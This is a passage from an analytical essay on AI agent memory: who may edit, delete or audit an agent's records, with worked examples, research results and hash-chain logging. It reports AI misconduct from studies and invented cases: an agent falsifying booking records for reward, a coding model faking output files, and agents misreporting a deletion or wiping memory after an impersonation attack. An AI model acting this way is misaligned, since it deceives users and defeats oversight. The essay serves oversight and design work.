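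The danger arises in reinforcement learning, a training method that gives an agent a numerical reward and makes whatever earned the reward more likely. In reward hacking, an agent obtains reward in an unintended way. DeChant describes a version that uses memory. If the reward depends on a performance figure that the agent reports from its own memory, the agent may discover that it gets more reward by altering its memory of its actions than by improving the actions.

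A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the travel company trains its agent on batches of 20 bookings. The agent earns 10 points for each booking it reports as correct and loses 2 points for each booking it double-checks, because checking uses computing time. Double-checking raises the number of correct bookings from 12 to 18. The agent writes its report from its memory store, and it loses 1 point for each record it changes from "wrong" to "correct".

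| What the agent does | Bookings that are correct | Bookings it reports as correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the checks, leaves records alone | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| Double-checks, leaves records alone | 18 | 18 | 180 − 40 = 140 |
| Skips the checks, changes 8 records | 12 | 20 | 200 − 8 = 192 |
| Double-checks, changes 2 records | 18 | 20 | 200 − 40 − 2 = 158 |

If the agent cannot change its records, double-checking earns 140 points and skipping the checks earns 120, so training favours double-checking. If it can change them, the highest-scoring strategy is to skip the checks and falsify eight records, which gives the company a perfect report even though eight bookings are wrong.

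Letting an agent edit its records also removes most of its reason to do better work. With locked records, the six extra correct bookings are worth 60 points, more than the 40 points the agent loses by checking. With editable records, those bookings only save the agent six edits, worth 6 points.

Locking the records does not solve the problem if the agent writes them. The agent could skip the checks and record all 20 bookings as correct from the start. That would earn 200 points, more than any strategy in the table, and the lock would preserve the false records. To prevent this, the company needs evidence that the agent doesn't write, such as the airlines' confirmations. If the company awarded points based on that evidence, double-checking would again earn 140 points and skipping the checks would earn 120, even if the agent could edit its memory freely.

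Immutable memories are still useful when the company can check only some of the reports. Say it compares a random quarter of them with the airlines' confirmations. For each false report it finds, it withholds the 10 points and deducts another 40. A false report then earns 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 points on average, which is worse than the zero points for admitting the error. But this works only if the agent commits to its reports before it learns which bookings the company will check. An agent that could edit its memory afterwards would correct the false records for those bookings and leave the other false ones in place.

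*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. The scoring rule itself may be flawed, so designers have to change what they reward, or the environment may give the agent unintended opportunities, which designers have to close. DeChant's example belongs to both categories, because the company rewards reports rather than the correct bookings it wants, and it also lets the agent alter the evidence. The fourth principle stops the agent from altering the evidence, but the company still rewards reports.

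*Tmax* (2026) describes a similar incident with a small coding model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a computer's command line. In one test, the model had to extract figures from financial documents, but it accidentally deleted the documents. It then created placeholder files with the same names and typed in the results by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. The attempt scored zero. The model fabricated files rather than changing its own memory, but, as in the example, it produced good-looking evidence instead of doing the work.

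The reward argument applies most directly to agents that still learn from rewards. A deployed agent whose weights no longer change can't exploit that training, although it could have learned to exploit rewards earlier. It could also learn similar behavior from remembered ratings, as the customer-service agent did when Shao and colleagues let it learn from its refunds. For other agents, the main reason to prevent them from editing their memories is accuracy.

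### Shaping a record without editing it

The fourth principle is ambiguous about whether an agent can create its own memories. DeChant writes that an agent should not be able to "add, delete, or change its memories", but an agent that could add nothing would have no episodic memory. He also concedes that someone has to edit memories, in a sense, when creating them. His two statements are consistent if a separate program records the memories automatically and the agent has no control over what it records.

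Many current systems lack this separation, because a language model decides what to write and how to word it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes several AI companions that work this way. One, Psycheros, instructs a summariser to pick out first-person memories of meaningful experiences, emotional tone and importance to the relationship. These memories are the model's account, and the user has not confirmed them. Another, Ombre-Brain, scores memories for importance and emotion and can move low-scoring ones to an archive. Whoever sets these scores influences which memories remain in everyday use.

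Suppose again that Helen's agent has booked the wrong date and blamed the airline. The agent could hide its mistake without editing a memory. It could leave the mistake out of the store, write "date changed" without saying who caused the change, or drop the episode from the weekly summary as unimportant. Even if the recording program has stored everything faithfully, the agent could retrieve the airline story in June but not the invoice.

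Control over retrieval may be the most important of these powers, because a memory affects the agent only when it reaches the prompt. Lin and colleagues report research in which a sufficiently prominent retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent used and in what order. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override newer evidence because it ranks higher in the search. An agent that may add records could exploit this by adding so many that a true but inconvenient record no longer appears among the closest matches.

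Designers can make such shaping visible. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording which items the software retrieved for each step and, when a program summarises them, the source material and the summariser's version. Investigators could then reconstruct what the agent could have known at a given moment. In Helen's case, they would see that the invoice was in the store and that the agent never retrieved it, but they would still have to work out why.

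This suggests a more precise version of the fourth principle. The agent should not control the first record of an episode or be able to change it later. It may summarise and select, provided people can compare the results with the source. But keeping the source records protects accuracy in a way that reduces privacy, because those are the records Helen might want to delete.

### False records that the agent cannot correct

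Accuracy is a good reason to lock a record only if the record was accurate to begin with. "Helen is a heart patient" was wrong when the program wrote it. If the agent later learns that the appointment was routine, the fourth principle stops it from changing the entry, so the error remains until a person notices it. A strict reading would also stop the agent from adding a correction.

Helen could take a long time to notice the entry's effect. Suppose the agent uses the entry for every trip she books, and she has a one-in-ten chance of noticing its effect each time. On average, the entry will have affected ten bookings by the time she notices. If it only makes the agent choose slightly more expensive fares, her chance of noticing may be much lower. A record planted by an attacker would be even harder to notice.

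Users do catch some errors. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* had to tell an AI companion that it had invented a romantic backstory for a fictional character. In another participant's role-play, a character's school grades improved over about two years, but the AI went back to describing a poor student. A third participant objected to being treated as introverted in every situation, and said that explicit corrections could help. These errors were easy to notice because they appeared in conversation. Users are less likely to notice an error in a record that only affects how an agent ranks flights.

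A workable compromise would let the agent propose a correction without changing the original memory. If the user accepts it, retrieval would return the corrected version or show both. This keeps a history that an inspector can check, but it does not satisfy someone who wants the original deleted. As *A Life of Its Own* says of one companion, "Superseding is not deletion." The agent could also use proposed corrections to steer the user, who will probably approve most of them without looking closely.

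### Separate permissions and borrowed credentials

DeChant admits that his second and fourth principles are in some tension, because users need an easy way to change stored memories, and an agent that can operate a computer may be able to change them the same way. As long as the user and the agent have separate identities, this is an ordinary access control problem. The software can let the user delete a record and refuse the same command from the agent.

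Commercial systems already offer part of this. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, developers can attach a memory store to an agent's workspace in read-only mode, and the file system then rejects the agent's writes. People can still correct bad memories through a separate programming interface, or fill a store before the agent starts work. In read-write mode, each change creates a new version, and the system records which session made it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a read-only store for a whole organisation and read-write stores for individual users.

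DeChant's proposal needs a permission between read-only and read-write, under which a recording program may create an entry once and only the user may later delete it. A read-only store would prevent the agent from adding entries, while a read-write store would let it change existing ones.

A memory tool that blocks edits to old entries offers little protection if the agent can open the same file with another program. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that their protections varied by tool and by mode. In the mode that bypasses the usual checks, only Gemini CLI's file tool still checked which path it was writing to, and nothing checked shell commands. In all 45 trials that tested for it, programs that an agent started inherited its permissions.

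Separate permissions stop working when the agent acts as the user. If Helen lets her travel agent use a browser where she is logged in to her account, the agent can open the memory settings and delete memories. The memory software receives a valid request from her account and cannot tell whether she or the agent sent it. The company could require her to confirm deletions on a separate device, such as her phone. That would make deletion less convenient, and it would fail if she had also given the agent access to her phone.

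Spoken or typed requests raise a similar difficulty. Under *AIM*'s rules, a system should delete a memory whenever its owner explicitly asks it to forget something. The agent then only carries out Helen's decision, which seems compatible with the purpose of the fourth principle. But it has to judge whether the request really came from her, and if it gets this wrong, an instruction hidden in a web page could trigger the deletion.

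In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) saw agents misjudge such requests. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran on OpenClaw with their own email accounts and lasting memory. OpenClaw describes its daily logs as append-only, which should mean that no one can change earlier entries, but the agents could modify all of their memory files.

One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already talked, the agent detected that the account number didn't match and refused to obey. But in a new private channel, it accepted the false name and followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past interactions.

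In another case, an agent named Ash agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner. She then asked it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email program and claimed the secret was gone. The owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities and did not estimate how often they occur. Their cases support the fourth principle, because an agent that cannot delete its memories cannot be persuaded to delete them. The cases also show that when a user asks for a deletion, the memory software has to verify who is asking and should confirm the deletion itself, so that the user does not depend on the agent's report.

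### Users who have misused the agent

Complete control would also allow users to destroy evidence against themselves. Suppose a customer uses the travel agent to book flights with stolen cards and then deletes the agent's memories of the bookings. He has a privacy interest in those memories, but the cardholders and the company have an interest in preserving them.

Letting users delete memories conflicts with one of the benefits DeChant claims for memory. Inspectors could not rely on an agent's memories to confirm peaceful use if the user could first remove the relevant episodes. He acknowledges more generally that the same records can both help with monitoring and harm privacy, and he leaves how to balance the two to further discussion.

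In February 2026, DeChant restated his principles in a forum post, this time giving complete control to users or, perhaps in some cases, to the relevant governing authorities. He does not say which cases he has in mind, or whether an authority could delete memories itself or only prevent a user from deleting them. The post drew little response, with 13 points and one comment by April, so the most useful objections come from people who work on related problems and were not answering him.

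A court could supervise an authority whose only power is to stop the deletion of particular records during an investigation. An authority with complete control could read everything, remove evidence of its own conduct and add episodes that never happened. DeChant lists governments among the likely invaders of privacy, so the limited power fits better with the rest of his argument.

Companies need limits as well. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI agents memory raises policy and privacy questions* (2025) quotes Joshua Joseph and Kevin Frazier, who argue that whoever decides what an agent remembers, and for how long, affects the balance of power between individuals and corporations. If a company could cancel any deletion by alleging misuse, users would have little control. One alternative is to let users delete whatever the agent can recall, while someone else keeps a log that the agent cannot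 read. The customer with the stolen cards then couldn't erase the evidence, but Helen's appointment might stay in the log too.

### Episodes that concern several people

An agent's memories often describe people who do not control it. DeChant fears that one member of a household could use a robot to spy on the others. User deletion would then protect the spy, who could keep useful recordings and delete embarrassing ones. The second principle does not benefit the people in the recordings unless they also count as users.

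Paul is in a milder version of this position, since the travel agent stores a sentence about him that Helen supplied. Information about one person can also end up in work about another. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* reported that an AI had put personal academic information into material about someone else, sometimes without first finding out whose it was.

Giving everyone mentioned in a record the power to delete it would also cause problems. Suppose Helen and a colleague, Ravi, plan a work trip with the same agent. Helen promises to pay for the hotel and mentions her heart appointment in the same conversation. If either of them can delete the record of that conversation, Helen can erase her promise, but if both have to agree, Ravi can make the agent keep her medical information by refusing.

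Dividing the record would be better, because Helen could then remove the remark about her health while the promise stays. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* calls for explicit consent and attribution for shared memory entries, which would at least show who contributed what. A record is harder to divide when a single sentence concerns both people. "Paul is driving me to my cardiology appointment" reveals Paul's plans and Helen's health, and removing his name might not hide his identity from anyone who knows she has one brother.

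People who have no proper way to request a deletion may pressure the agent instead. Ash, the agent that claimed to have deleted the secret, had also named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained and rejected Ash's offer to remove the name from the post. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash, under pressure, deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its long-term memory and daily logs. Its assurance that the record was gone was misleading, because the conversation was still in its context window.

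Alex was not Ash's owner and had no authority over its memory, but the privacy complaint was justified. Under DeChant's principles, only Ash's owner, not Ash itself, should have been able to delete the names. That would have protected the memory from manipulation, but Alex would have had to rely on the owner's goodwill. A fair version of the proposal would let people in Alex's position ask someone other than the agent to remove the part that concerns them, without giving them control over the rest.

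## The case for agents that edit their own memories

Many engineers who build memory systems let the agent change its own records, though DeChant would forbid this because an agent might falsify them. The engineers allow it because stored facts go out of date and contradict one another, and old records crowd useful ones out of the prompt. Somebody has to tidy the store, and few users will do it. A single store in Anthropic's managed service, for example, can hold 2,000 memories. A person who spent 15 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to read them once, while the agent kept adding more.

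A crowded memory can cause two problems when an agent searches it. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a search that returns too few memories may omit something essential, while one that returns too many floods the model with irrelevant text and makes its answers worse. Helen cannot sort her travel agent's records between the time she makes a request and the time the agent searches them.

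Builders also want agents to improve with experience. Anthropic presents its memory tool as a way for agents to build up knowledge, keep track of a project across sessions and use what they learned before. An agent that could only add records would keep its early mistakes alongside what it learned later.

### Four ways to give an agent control

MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, borrows its design from computer operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory and an external store serves as the disk. The language model controls what moves between them by calling functions that save text to the store, search it, or rewrite a short set of notes that stays in the prompt.

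In the design that mem0's developers published in 2025, the model has a narrower choice. For each new fact, it picks one of four operations:

- **Add** stores the fact as a new record.
- **Update** rewrites an existing record to take account of the fact.
- **Delete** removes a record that the fact contradicts.
- **No change** leaves the store as it is, for instance because it already contains the fact.

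A-MEM, also from 2025, lets a new memory change old ones more widely. The program stores each memory as a note with keywords, tags and a description of its context. The model links each new note to related ones and may then rewrite their tags and descriptions. One message from Helen could therefore alter several notes about things she did not mention.

In these three systems, the model follows written instructions and gets no feedback on whether it chose well. Yan and colleagues show how this can go wrong. A user who already had a dog called Buddy said he had adopted another called Scout. An untrained model treated this as a contradiction, deleted the memories of Buddy and added one about Scout. Their system, Memory-R1, trains a model to choose among mem0's four operations. The trained model combined the two facts into one record.

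The training uses reinforcement learning. In one version, the model proposes several operations for the same new fact. For each proposal, the software changes the store accordingly, and a second model with fixed weights uses the result to answer a question. Proposal *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if the answer exactly matches the known correct one, and 0 otherwise. The software then compares each proposal with the rest of its group:

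*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

If two of four proposals lead to correct answers, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful proposals score +1 and the others −1. Training makes operations with positive scores more likely, without anyone having to label the right operation in advance.

Since the reward depends on known answers and not on the agent's own report, the model cannot raise it by inventing successes, as the agent in the bookings example did. But training does not reward the model for keeping records that none of the questions concern, even though an inspector might need them.

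Yan and colleagues trained the system on only 152 questions and tested it on 1,307 others about long conversations. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, its answers overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 45.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 30.4 for mem0. A judging model scored its answers at 62.7 and mem0's at 45.7.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this gain. A version of the system trained to imitate GPT-5's choices scored 42.8 on overlap and 58.8 with the judge. Memory-R1 also trains the model that answers the questions, which learns to pick out the relevant memories from the 60 the search returns. Without that training, the system scored 47.8 with the judge. Much of the improvement therefore came from making better use of the stored memories, which an agent could do without permission to edit them.

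These scores measure answers, so they can miss damage to the records. In one case that Yan and colleagues present as a success, a woman likes turtles but is allergic to them. The untrained model deleted the fact that she likes turtles. The trained model kept it, but its new record listed cockroaches among the reptiles that cause her allergy.

### What happens when Helen moves

Helen lived in Manchester until August, and the travel agent stored "Helen flies from Manchester". In September she tells it that she has moved to Edinburgh but will spend Christmas week with her parents in Manchester.

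In a store that works like mem0, the program finds the old record and gives it to the model with Helen's message. A careful model would update the record to "Helen flies from Edinburgh, except in Christmas week, when she flies from Manchester", but a careless one would write only "Helen flies from Edinburgh". In a store that works like A-MEM, the model might also revise a linked note about her usual car park at Manchester airport.

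In an agent-immutable store, a recording program adds the September message without changing the old record. A search that ranks records only by similarity may then return a dozen old bookings from Manchester ahead of the one message about the move. But if the software has linked the message to the old record as a correction, the search can return the message whenever it finds that record.

| Later request | Careful edit | Careless edit | Appended message, no link | Appended message, linked |
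|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flight to Rome in October | Edinburgh | Edinburgh | Possibly Manchester | Edinburgh |
| A flight to Oslo in Christmas week | Manchester | Edinburgh, wrongly | Manchester, perhaps by luck | Manchester |
| "Why did you book Manchester in August?" | The old home is missing from the record | The old home is missing from the record | The old record explains it | The old record explains it |

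To link the message to the right record in an append-only store, a program must recognise that the two conflict, which is the same judgement that the update operation requires. A model can get it wrong in either design. Someone can repair a bad link because the original words are still in the store, but a careless edit loses the exception for Christmas unless the system kept her message somewhere else.

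The append-only design also has drawbacks. The store grows with every correction, and it keeps Helen's old address even though she may no longer need it.

### Deleting experiences that mislead

Agents also store records of how they carried out earlier tasks and use them as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an agent keeps or discards such records. The three agents tested ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path of a car, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Each began with 100 or 180 past examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

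Depending on the policy, an agent added nothing to its memory after each task, added everything, or added only the attempts that an evaluator approved. The lenient evaluator was a language model. For the strict one, the researchers simulated a human reviewer by comparing each attempt with the correct answer. Some policies also deleted any record that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average.

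| Policy | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what the language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, and delete poor performers | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, and delete poor performers | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

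Agents that kept everything did worse than agents that learned nothing, which supports the builders' complaint about memory stores that only grow. Xiong and colleagues traced the harm to a tendency they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent produces a similar output, whether or not the old output was right. If the old output was wrong and the agent stores its new attempt, the error can spread to later tasks.

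To confirm this, they ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved examples but replaced its past outputs with correct ones. The corrected version did better from the start. The gap widened as the tasks went on when the agent added everything to memory or relied on the language model's approval.

Some of the deleted records were not obviously wrong. They resembled the new task but did not help the agent produce a similar output. A user looking through a list of memories would probably keep such a record, since the record alone might give no reason to remove it.

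The experiment supports deleting memories more than it supports letting the agent delete them. A fixed rule removed the records, and it worked well only when the evaluator knew the correct answers. When a language model supplied the ratings, deletion lowered the score on network attacks by more than seven points. A deployed agent that judges its own work is more like that language model than like the evaluator that knew the answers. The travel company could rate bookings more reliably by checking them against the airlines' confirmations, and a separate program could then delete the misleading records.

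### Rewriting the same notes repeatedly

When an agent edits its memory repeatedly, each edit builds on the last, so small errors can accumulate. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this under conditions that should have favoured the agent.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 started with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without memory. It was given the correct solutions and condensed them into written lessons. When it did this for all the puzzles at once, it still solved them all. When it revised its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles by the tenth round.

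The researchers then repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles, each of which the model had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of revision. The model now failed all ten attempts on 13 of the puzzles.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, they restricted what the model could do when it updated its notes:

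| What the model may do with its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones out of view | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Locking the old notes closed only 6.8 points of the 33.4-point accuracy gap between rewriting notes and keeping raw records. The model still read its earlier mistakes and wrote new notes that resembled them. Letting it delete notes as well raised accuracy by another 14 points. These results are evidence against rewriting, but also against a strict ban on deletion by agents.

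In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent on a simulated shopping site had stored a procedure that led it to keep clicking through to the next page of results instead of buying anything. Deleting that one entry raised its success rate.

More capable models also had trouble. Four of them, run as general-purpose coding agents with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete their memories, improved at first and later declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and had fallen to 68% by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, though this was still better than its 40% without memory.

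The researchers also tried seven published memory systems, including mem0, Letta (which grew out of MemGPT) and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a 2025 method in which an agent keeps updating a playbook of lessons. Each system's performance declined from its peak in at least one setting. In a text-based simulation of household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 54% of tasks without memory, 79% with ACE and 90% with the raw records. In a simulation of everyday apps, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with ACE, at 74%, compared with 70% for the best selection of raw records.

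The lessons tended to lose the conditions under which they applied. A lesson about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. Liang and colleagues found the same kind of error in notes about permissions. Mixing different tasks in one update sped up the decline.

This evidence is most relevant to records like Helen's planning habit, a general rule drawn from several trips. It is less relevant to changing "Manchester" to "Edinburgh", because updating a single fact requires much less interpretation. Zhang and colleagues also put the whole memory into the prompt, which no agent could do with years of raw records. They accept that agents will eventually need to condense what they store.

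In another experiment, the agent could choose whether to keep, delete or condense each episode. It filled its store with raw episodes and condensed few of them, and it generally did better than an agent that had to condense everything. Disabling condensation worked about as well. So an agent that controls its memory may keep its source records if the system makes that easy.

### Forgetting that serves performance

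Some systems estimate how likely each memory is to be useful again and remove those with the lowest estimates, without judging whether they are true. The estimate usually depends on how recently and how often the agent has used the memory, and sometimes on a model's rating of its importance.

A simple version gives each record a strength that halves every 30 days after its last retrieval:

strength = importance × 2^(−*days*/30)

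The program deletes a record when its strength falls below 1. If a model gives Helen's seat preference an importance of 2, that record lasts 30 days if unused. If it gives the summary of her hospital visit an importance of 8, the summary lasts 90 days. Each retrieval restarts the countdown, so if Helen travels every two months and the agent consults the summary each time, the summary never expires.

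This kind of forgetting can save a lot of space. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deleted records the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period. With the lenient evaluator, the rule cut the hospital-records agent's memory from 1,881 entries to 379, and the agent's accuracy fell from 31.4% to 30.3%. When they capped that agent's memory at its original 100 entries and kept replacing the least useful ones, it still did better than an agent with a fixed memory.

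But these rules don't carry out anyone's request for erasure. They keep what is useful, and sensitive information is often useful. Helen's heart condition, real or supposed, affects which fares the agent offers her, so the agent will keep retrieving it. The rule might also delete the airline's promise of a refund because nobody has asked about it for three months. Helen wants a particular record deleted at a time she chooses, but her request doesn't affect what the rule deletes or when.

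Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, recommends periodically deleting memory files that have gone unopened for a long time. This is sensible maintenance, but a developer who follows it will still need a separate way to delete what a user asks to remove.

### Keeping old versions

Designers can let the agent edit its current memories but give it no access to the saved earlier versions. The agent then works with a tidy set of memories, and a person can see what it changed and reverse a bad edit.

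Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, save a snapshot of the whole memory after every change, with a short description of what changed. A user can then ask in ordinary words to go back, for instance to "before I moved to Edinburgh". The software ranks the descriptions by the words they share with the request, ranks them again by similarity of meaning, and combines the two positions:

score = 1/(60 + rank by words) + 1/(60 + rank by meaning)

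The formula favours snapshots that rank well by both words and meaning. A snapshot that comes second in both rankings scores 2/62, or about 0.0323, while one that comes first by words and fourth by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/64, or about 0.0320. Another model then re-ranks the leading candidates, and the software restores the top one.

Restoring an agent's memory store to an earlier state works better than telling the model to ignore what it has learned since. Su and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions as of an earlier date. The model scored 19.3 out of 100 when it was given the whole history and told to disregard the later part, 28.9 when they searched the store without restoring it, and 36.1 when they restored the store with ChronoMem.

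Finding the right snapshot is much harder. In tests on long conversations, ChronoMem ranked the correct version first for only 20.5% of requests and in its top five for 38.9%. After restoring a version, it discards all later ones, so restoring the wrong one can destroy good memories. The software should at least show the user what it is about to restore and what would be lost.

Restoring a whole snapshot is also a crude way to fix one bad record. If Helen restores the August snapshot to undo a mistaken update about her airport, she loses every preference and booking the agent has recorded since August. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI service keeps separate revisions of each memory, so a developer can restore one record and leave the rest. That is safer for unrelated memories, but summaries made from the bad record will still contain the error. Neither method cancels a flight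 the agent has already booked.

Anthropic's managed service saves a new version of a memory at every change. It keeps old versions for 30 days and the most recent ones for longer. A developer can undo a change by retrieving an earlier version and writing its content back. If an agent deletes a memory, its versions remain in the history, and the developer can use them to create the memory again.

Anthropic's *Memory Versions* explains that only redaction can alter a saved version. Redaction removes the content but keeps the record of who made the change and when. When an agent makes a change, the history records the session but not the user who started it, so an investigator would have to look up the session to find out more. After several months, the older versions may also be gone unless the company exported them.

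This arrangement provides much of the accuracy DeChant wanted from immutable memory while letting the agent edit freely. It also means that an ordinary deletion leaves the old text in the history for a time.

Anthropic's separate memory tool leaves these decisions to the developer. The model can issue commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete files, and the developer's application carries them out. One command can delete a folder and everything in it. The model's instructions include keeping its memory folder organised, so some editing is part of its normal work. The files are stored in the developer's system, so old versions survive only if the developer keeps them.

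The developer can also refuse requests, for example by accepting new files but rejecting every edit and deletion. Anthropic recommends returning an error if the model tries to create a file that already exists, but allows developers to overwrite the old file instead, which lets the model replace a record by creating it again.

### Limiting what a write can do

The simplest way to restrict an agent's edits in advance is to make a memory store read-only, which suits material such as the travel company's refund policy. Anthropic advises developers to use read-only stores for anything the agent does not need to modify, to protect against planted memories. However, stores in its managed service are writable by default.

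Louck's defence against poisoned memories uses a more selective method. It lets the agent write records but limits what each one can authorise according to its origin. If the travel agent reads a hotel's website and writes "Helen always wants travel insurance", the sentence is stored among her preferences but has only the website's authority, so the agent isn't allowed to buy insurance based on it.

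Summaries make this harder. If a summary combines Helen's instructions with text from the website, a cautious system gives the whole summary the website's low authority. The agent must then ask Helen to confirm things she has already told it. Keeping the sources apart would avoid this, but then the agent could condense less of its memory.

A memory can also come from someone with authority and still be inaccurate. "Helen is a heart patient" came from Helen's own message, so it could carry her authority even though the program misunderstood her. Checking where memories came from would catch the website's claim but not this mistake.

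Human approval can catch such mistakes, if people have time to look. Anthropic's managed service has a process called dreaming, which condenses a store into a new one and leaves the original unchanged. A developer can compare the two before switching the agent to the new store. Given what Zhang and colleagues found about repeated rewriting, it would be wise to use the original as the source for the next round too, rather than the condensed version.

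Users cannot approve every change, for the same reason they cannot maintain thousands of records. A system could ask them only about changes that affect spending, permissions or health, or that remove something they said themselves. It would also have to show the old and new wording together. Otherwise, Helen might approve "Helen flies from Edinburgh" because it is true, without noticing that the exception for Christmas has been removed.

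## The case for keeping records that cannot be erased

A version history lets a developer undo an agent's bad edit, but the old versions may be gone by the time someone needs them as evidence. If a thief uses a stolen card to buy a flight through a travel company's agent, the cardholder might not notice the charge for six weeks. If the company keeps old versions of the agent's memories for only 30 days, it may no longer have the text that shows who ordered the ticket.

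The agent and the customer who used the card both have reasons to erase that text. The company may too, since it would rather not give a court proof of its mistakes. If none of the three can remove the records, an investigator or a court can still find out what happened.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to show how a missing record can keep an investigator from reaching a conclusion. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. Its policy requires a person to first approve a grant, a recorded permission that names the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the mail gateway recorded a delivery, but the complete log of grants contains no matching permission, which refutes the firm's claim. A second email also has no surviving grant, but a storage migration destroyed the log for that hour. The grant may have been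 in the lost part, so the investigator can only call the case undecidable.

Someone who can delete entries could therefore leave it unclear whether a violation occurred, even when the full record would have proved it. They could also harm an innocent person. If a colleague deleted a genuine grant of permission and nobody noticed the gap, an authorised email would look like a violation.

### What a hash chain proves

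Engineers can make changes to a file detectable, even if they cannot stop the machine's administrator from overwriting it when that administrator is determined. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' work, traces this technique to Haber and Stornetta, who linked records together to prove when they were made. Schneier and Kelsey later adapted it to protect existing log entries on a computer that an attacker might take over.

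The technique relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *entry*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function and *i* is the entry's position in the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that builds its log this way and checks an agent's permissions from a separate machine.

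A toy version, simple enough to work by hand, uses three payments from one of Helen's trips. Each entry's fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of the amount in pounds and three times the previous fingerprint. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Original calculation | Fingerprint | After someone changes the fee to £15 | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fare, £180 | 0 × 3 + 180 = 180 | 80 | 0 × 3 + 180 = 180 | 80 |
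| 2. Change fee, £45 | 80 × 3 + 45 = 285 | 85 | 80 × 3 + 15 = 255 | 55 |
| 3. Refund, £20 | 85 × 3 + 20 = 275 | 75 | 55 × 3 + 20 = 185 | 85 |

If a forger changes only the fee, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 55 for the second entry, where the log still has 85. If the forger replaces that fingerprint too, the third entry no longer matches. By recalculating everything, the forger can make the chain consistent again, but it now ends in 85 instead of 75. Someone who wrote down 75 elsewhere will notice, while someone who has only the log will not. (The toy rule would miss a fee of £145, which also gives 85. SHA-256 makes such coincidences practically impossible to find.)

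For this reason, engineers deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party, which they call anchoring. An anchor also reveals when someone has removed entries from the end of a log, which the chain alone can't show because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. *aiAuthZ* suggests using a public log or storage that locks files against later changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without an anchor, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

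A valid chain does not show that its entries are true, since it preserves false entries too. It also cannot show that the log is complete, because an event that nobody recorded has no fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Zhao proves this limit with two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends emails *a* and *b* with permission and records them. In the second, it also sends *c* without permission and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, and every hash and signature is valid in both. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict either way, so approving the agent's conduct would be wrong in the second history.

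Zhao, Dai and colleagues tested this in a 2026 preprint by introducing 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect from the proof.

The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write, like the airlines' confirmations in the bookings example. Whatever writes this record must be at a point that every relevant action passes through. Financial auditors similarly compare a company's books with confirmations from third parties. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. But the investigator can't be sure the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. Records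 also can't show what someone understood when they clicked "approve".

### A memory store with no ordinary deletion

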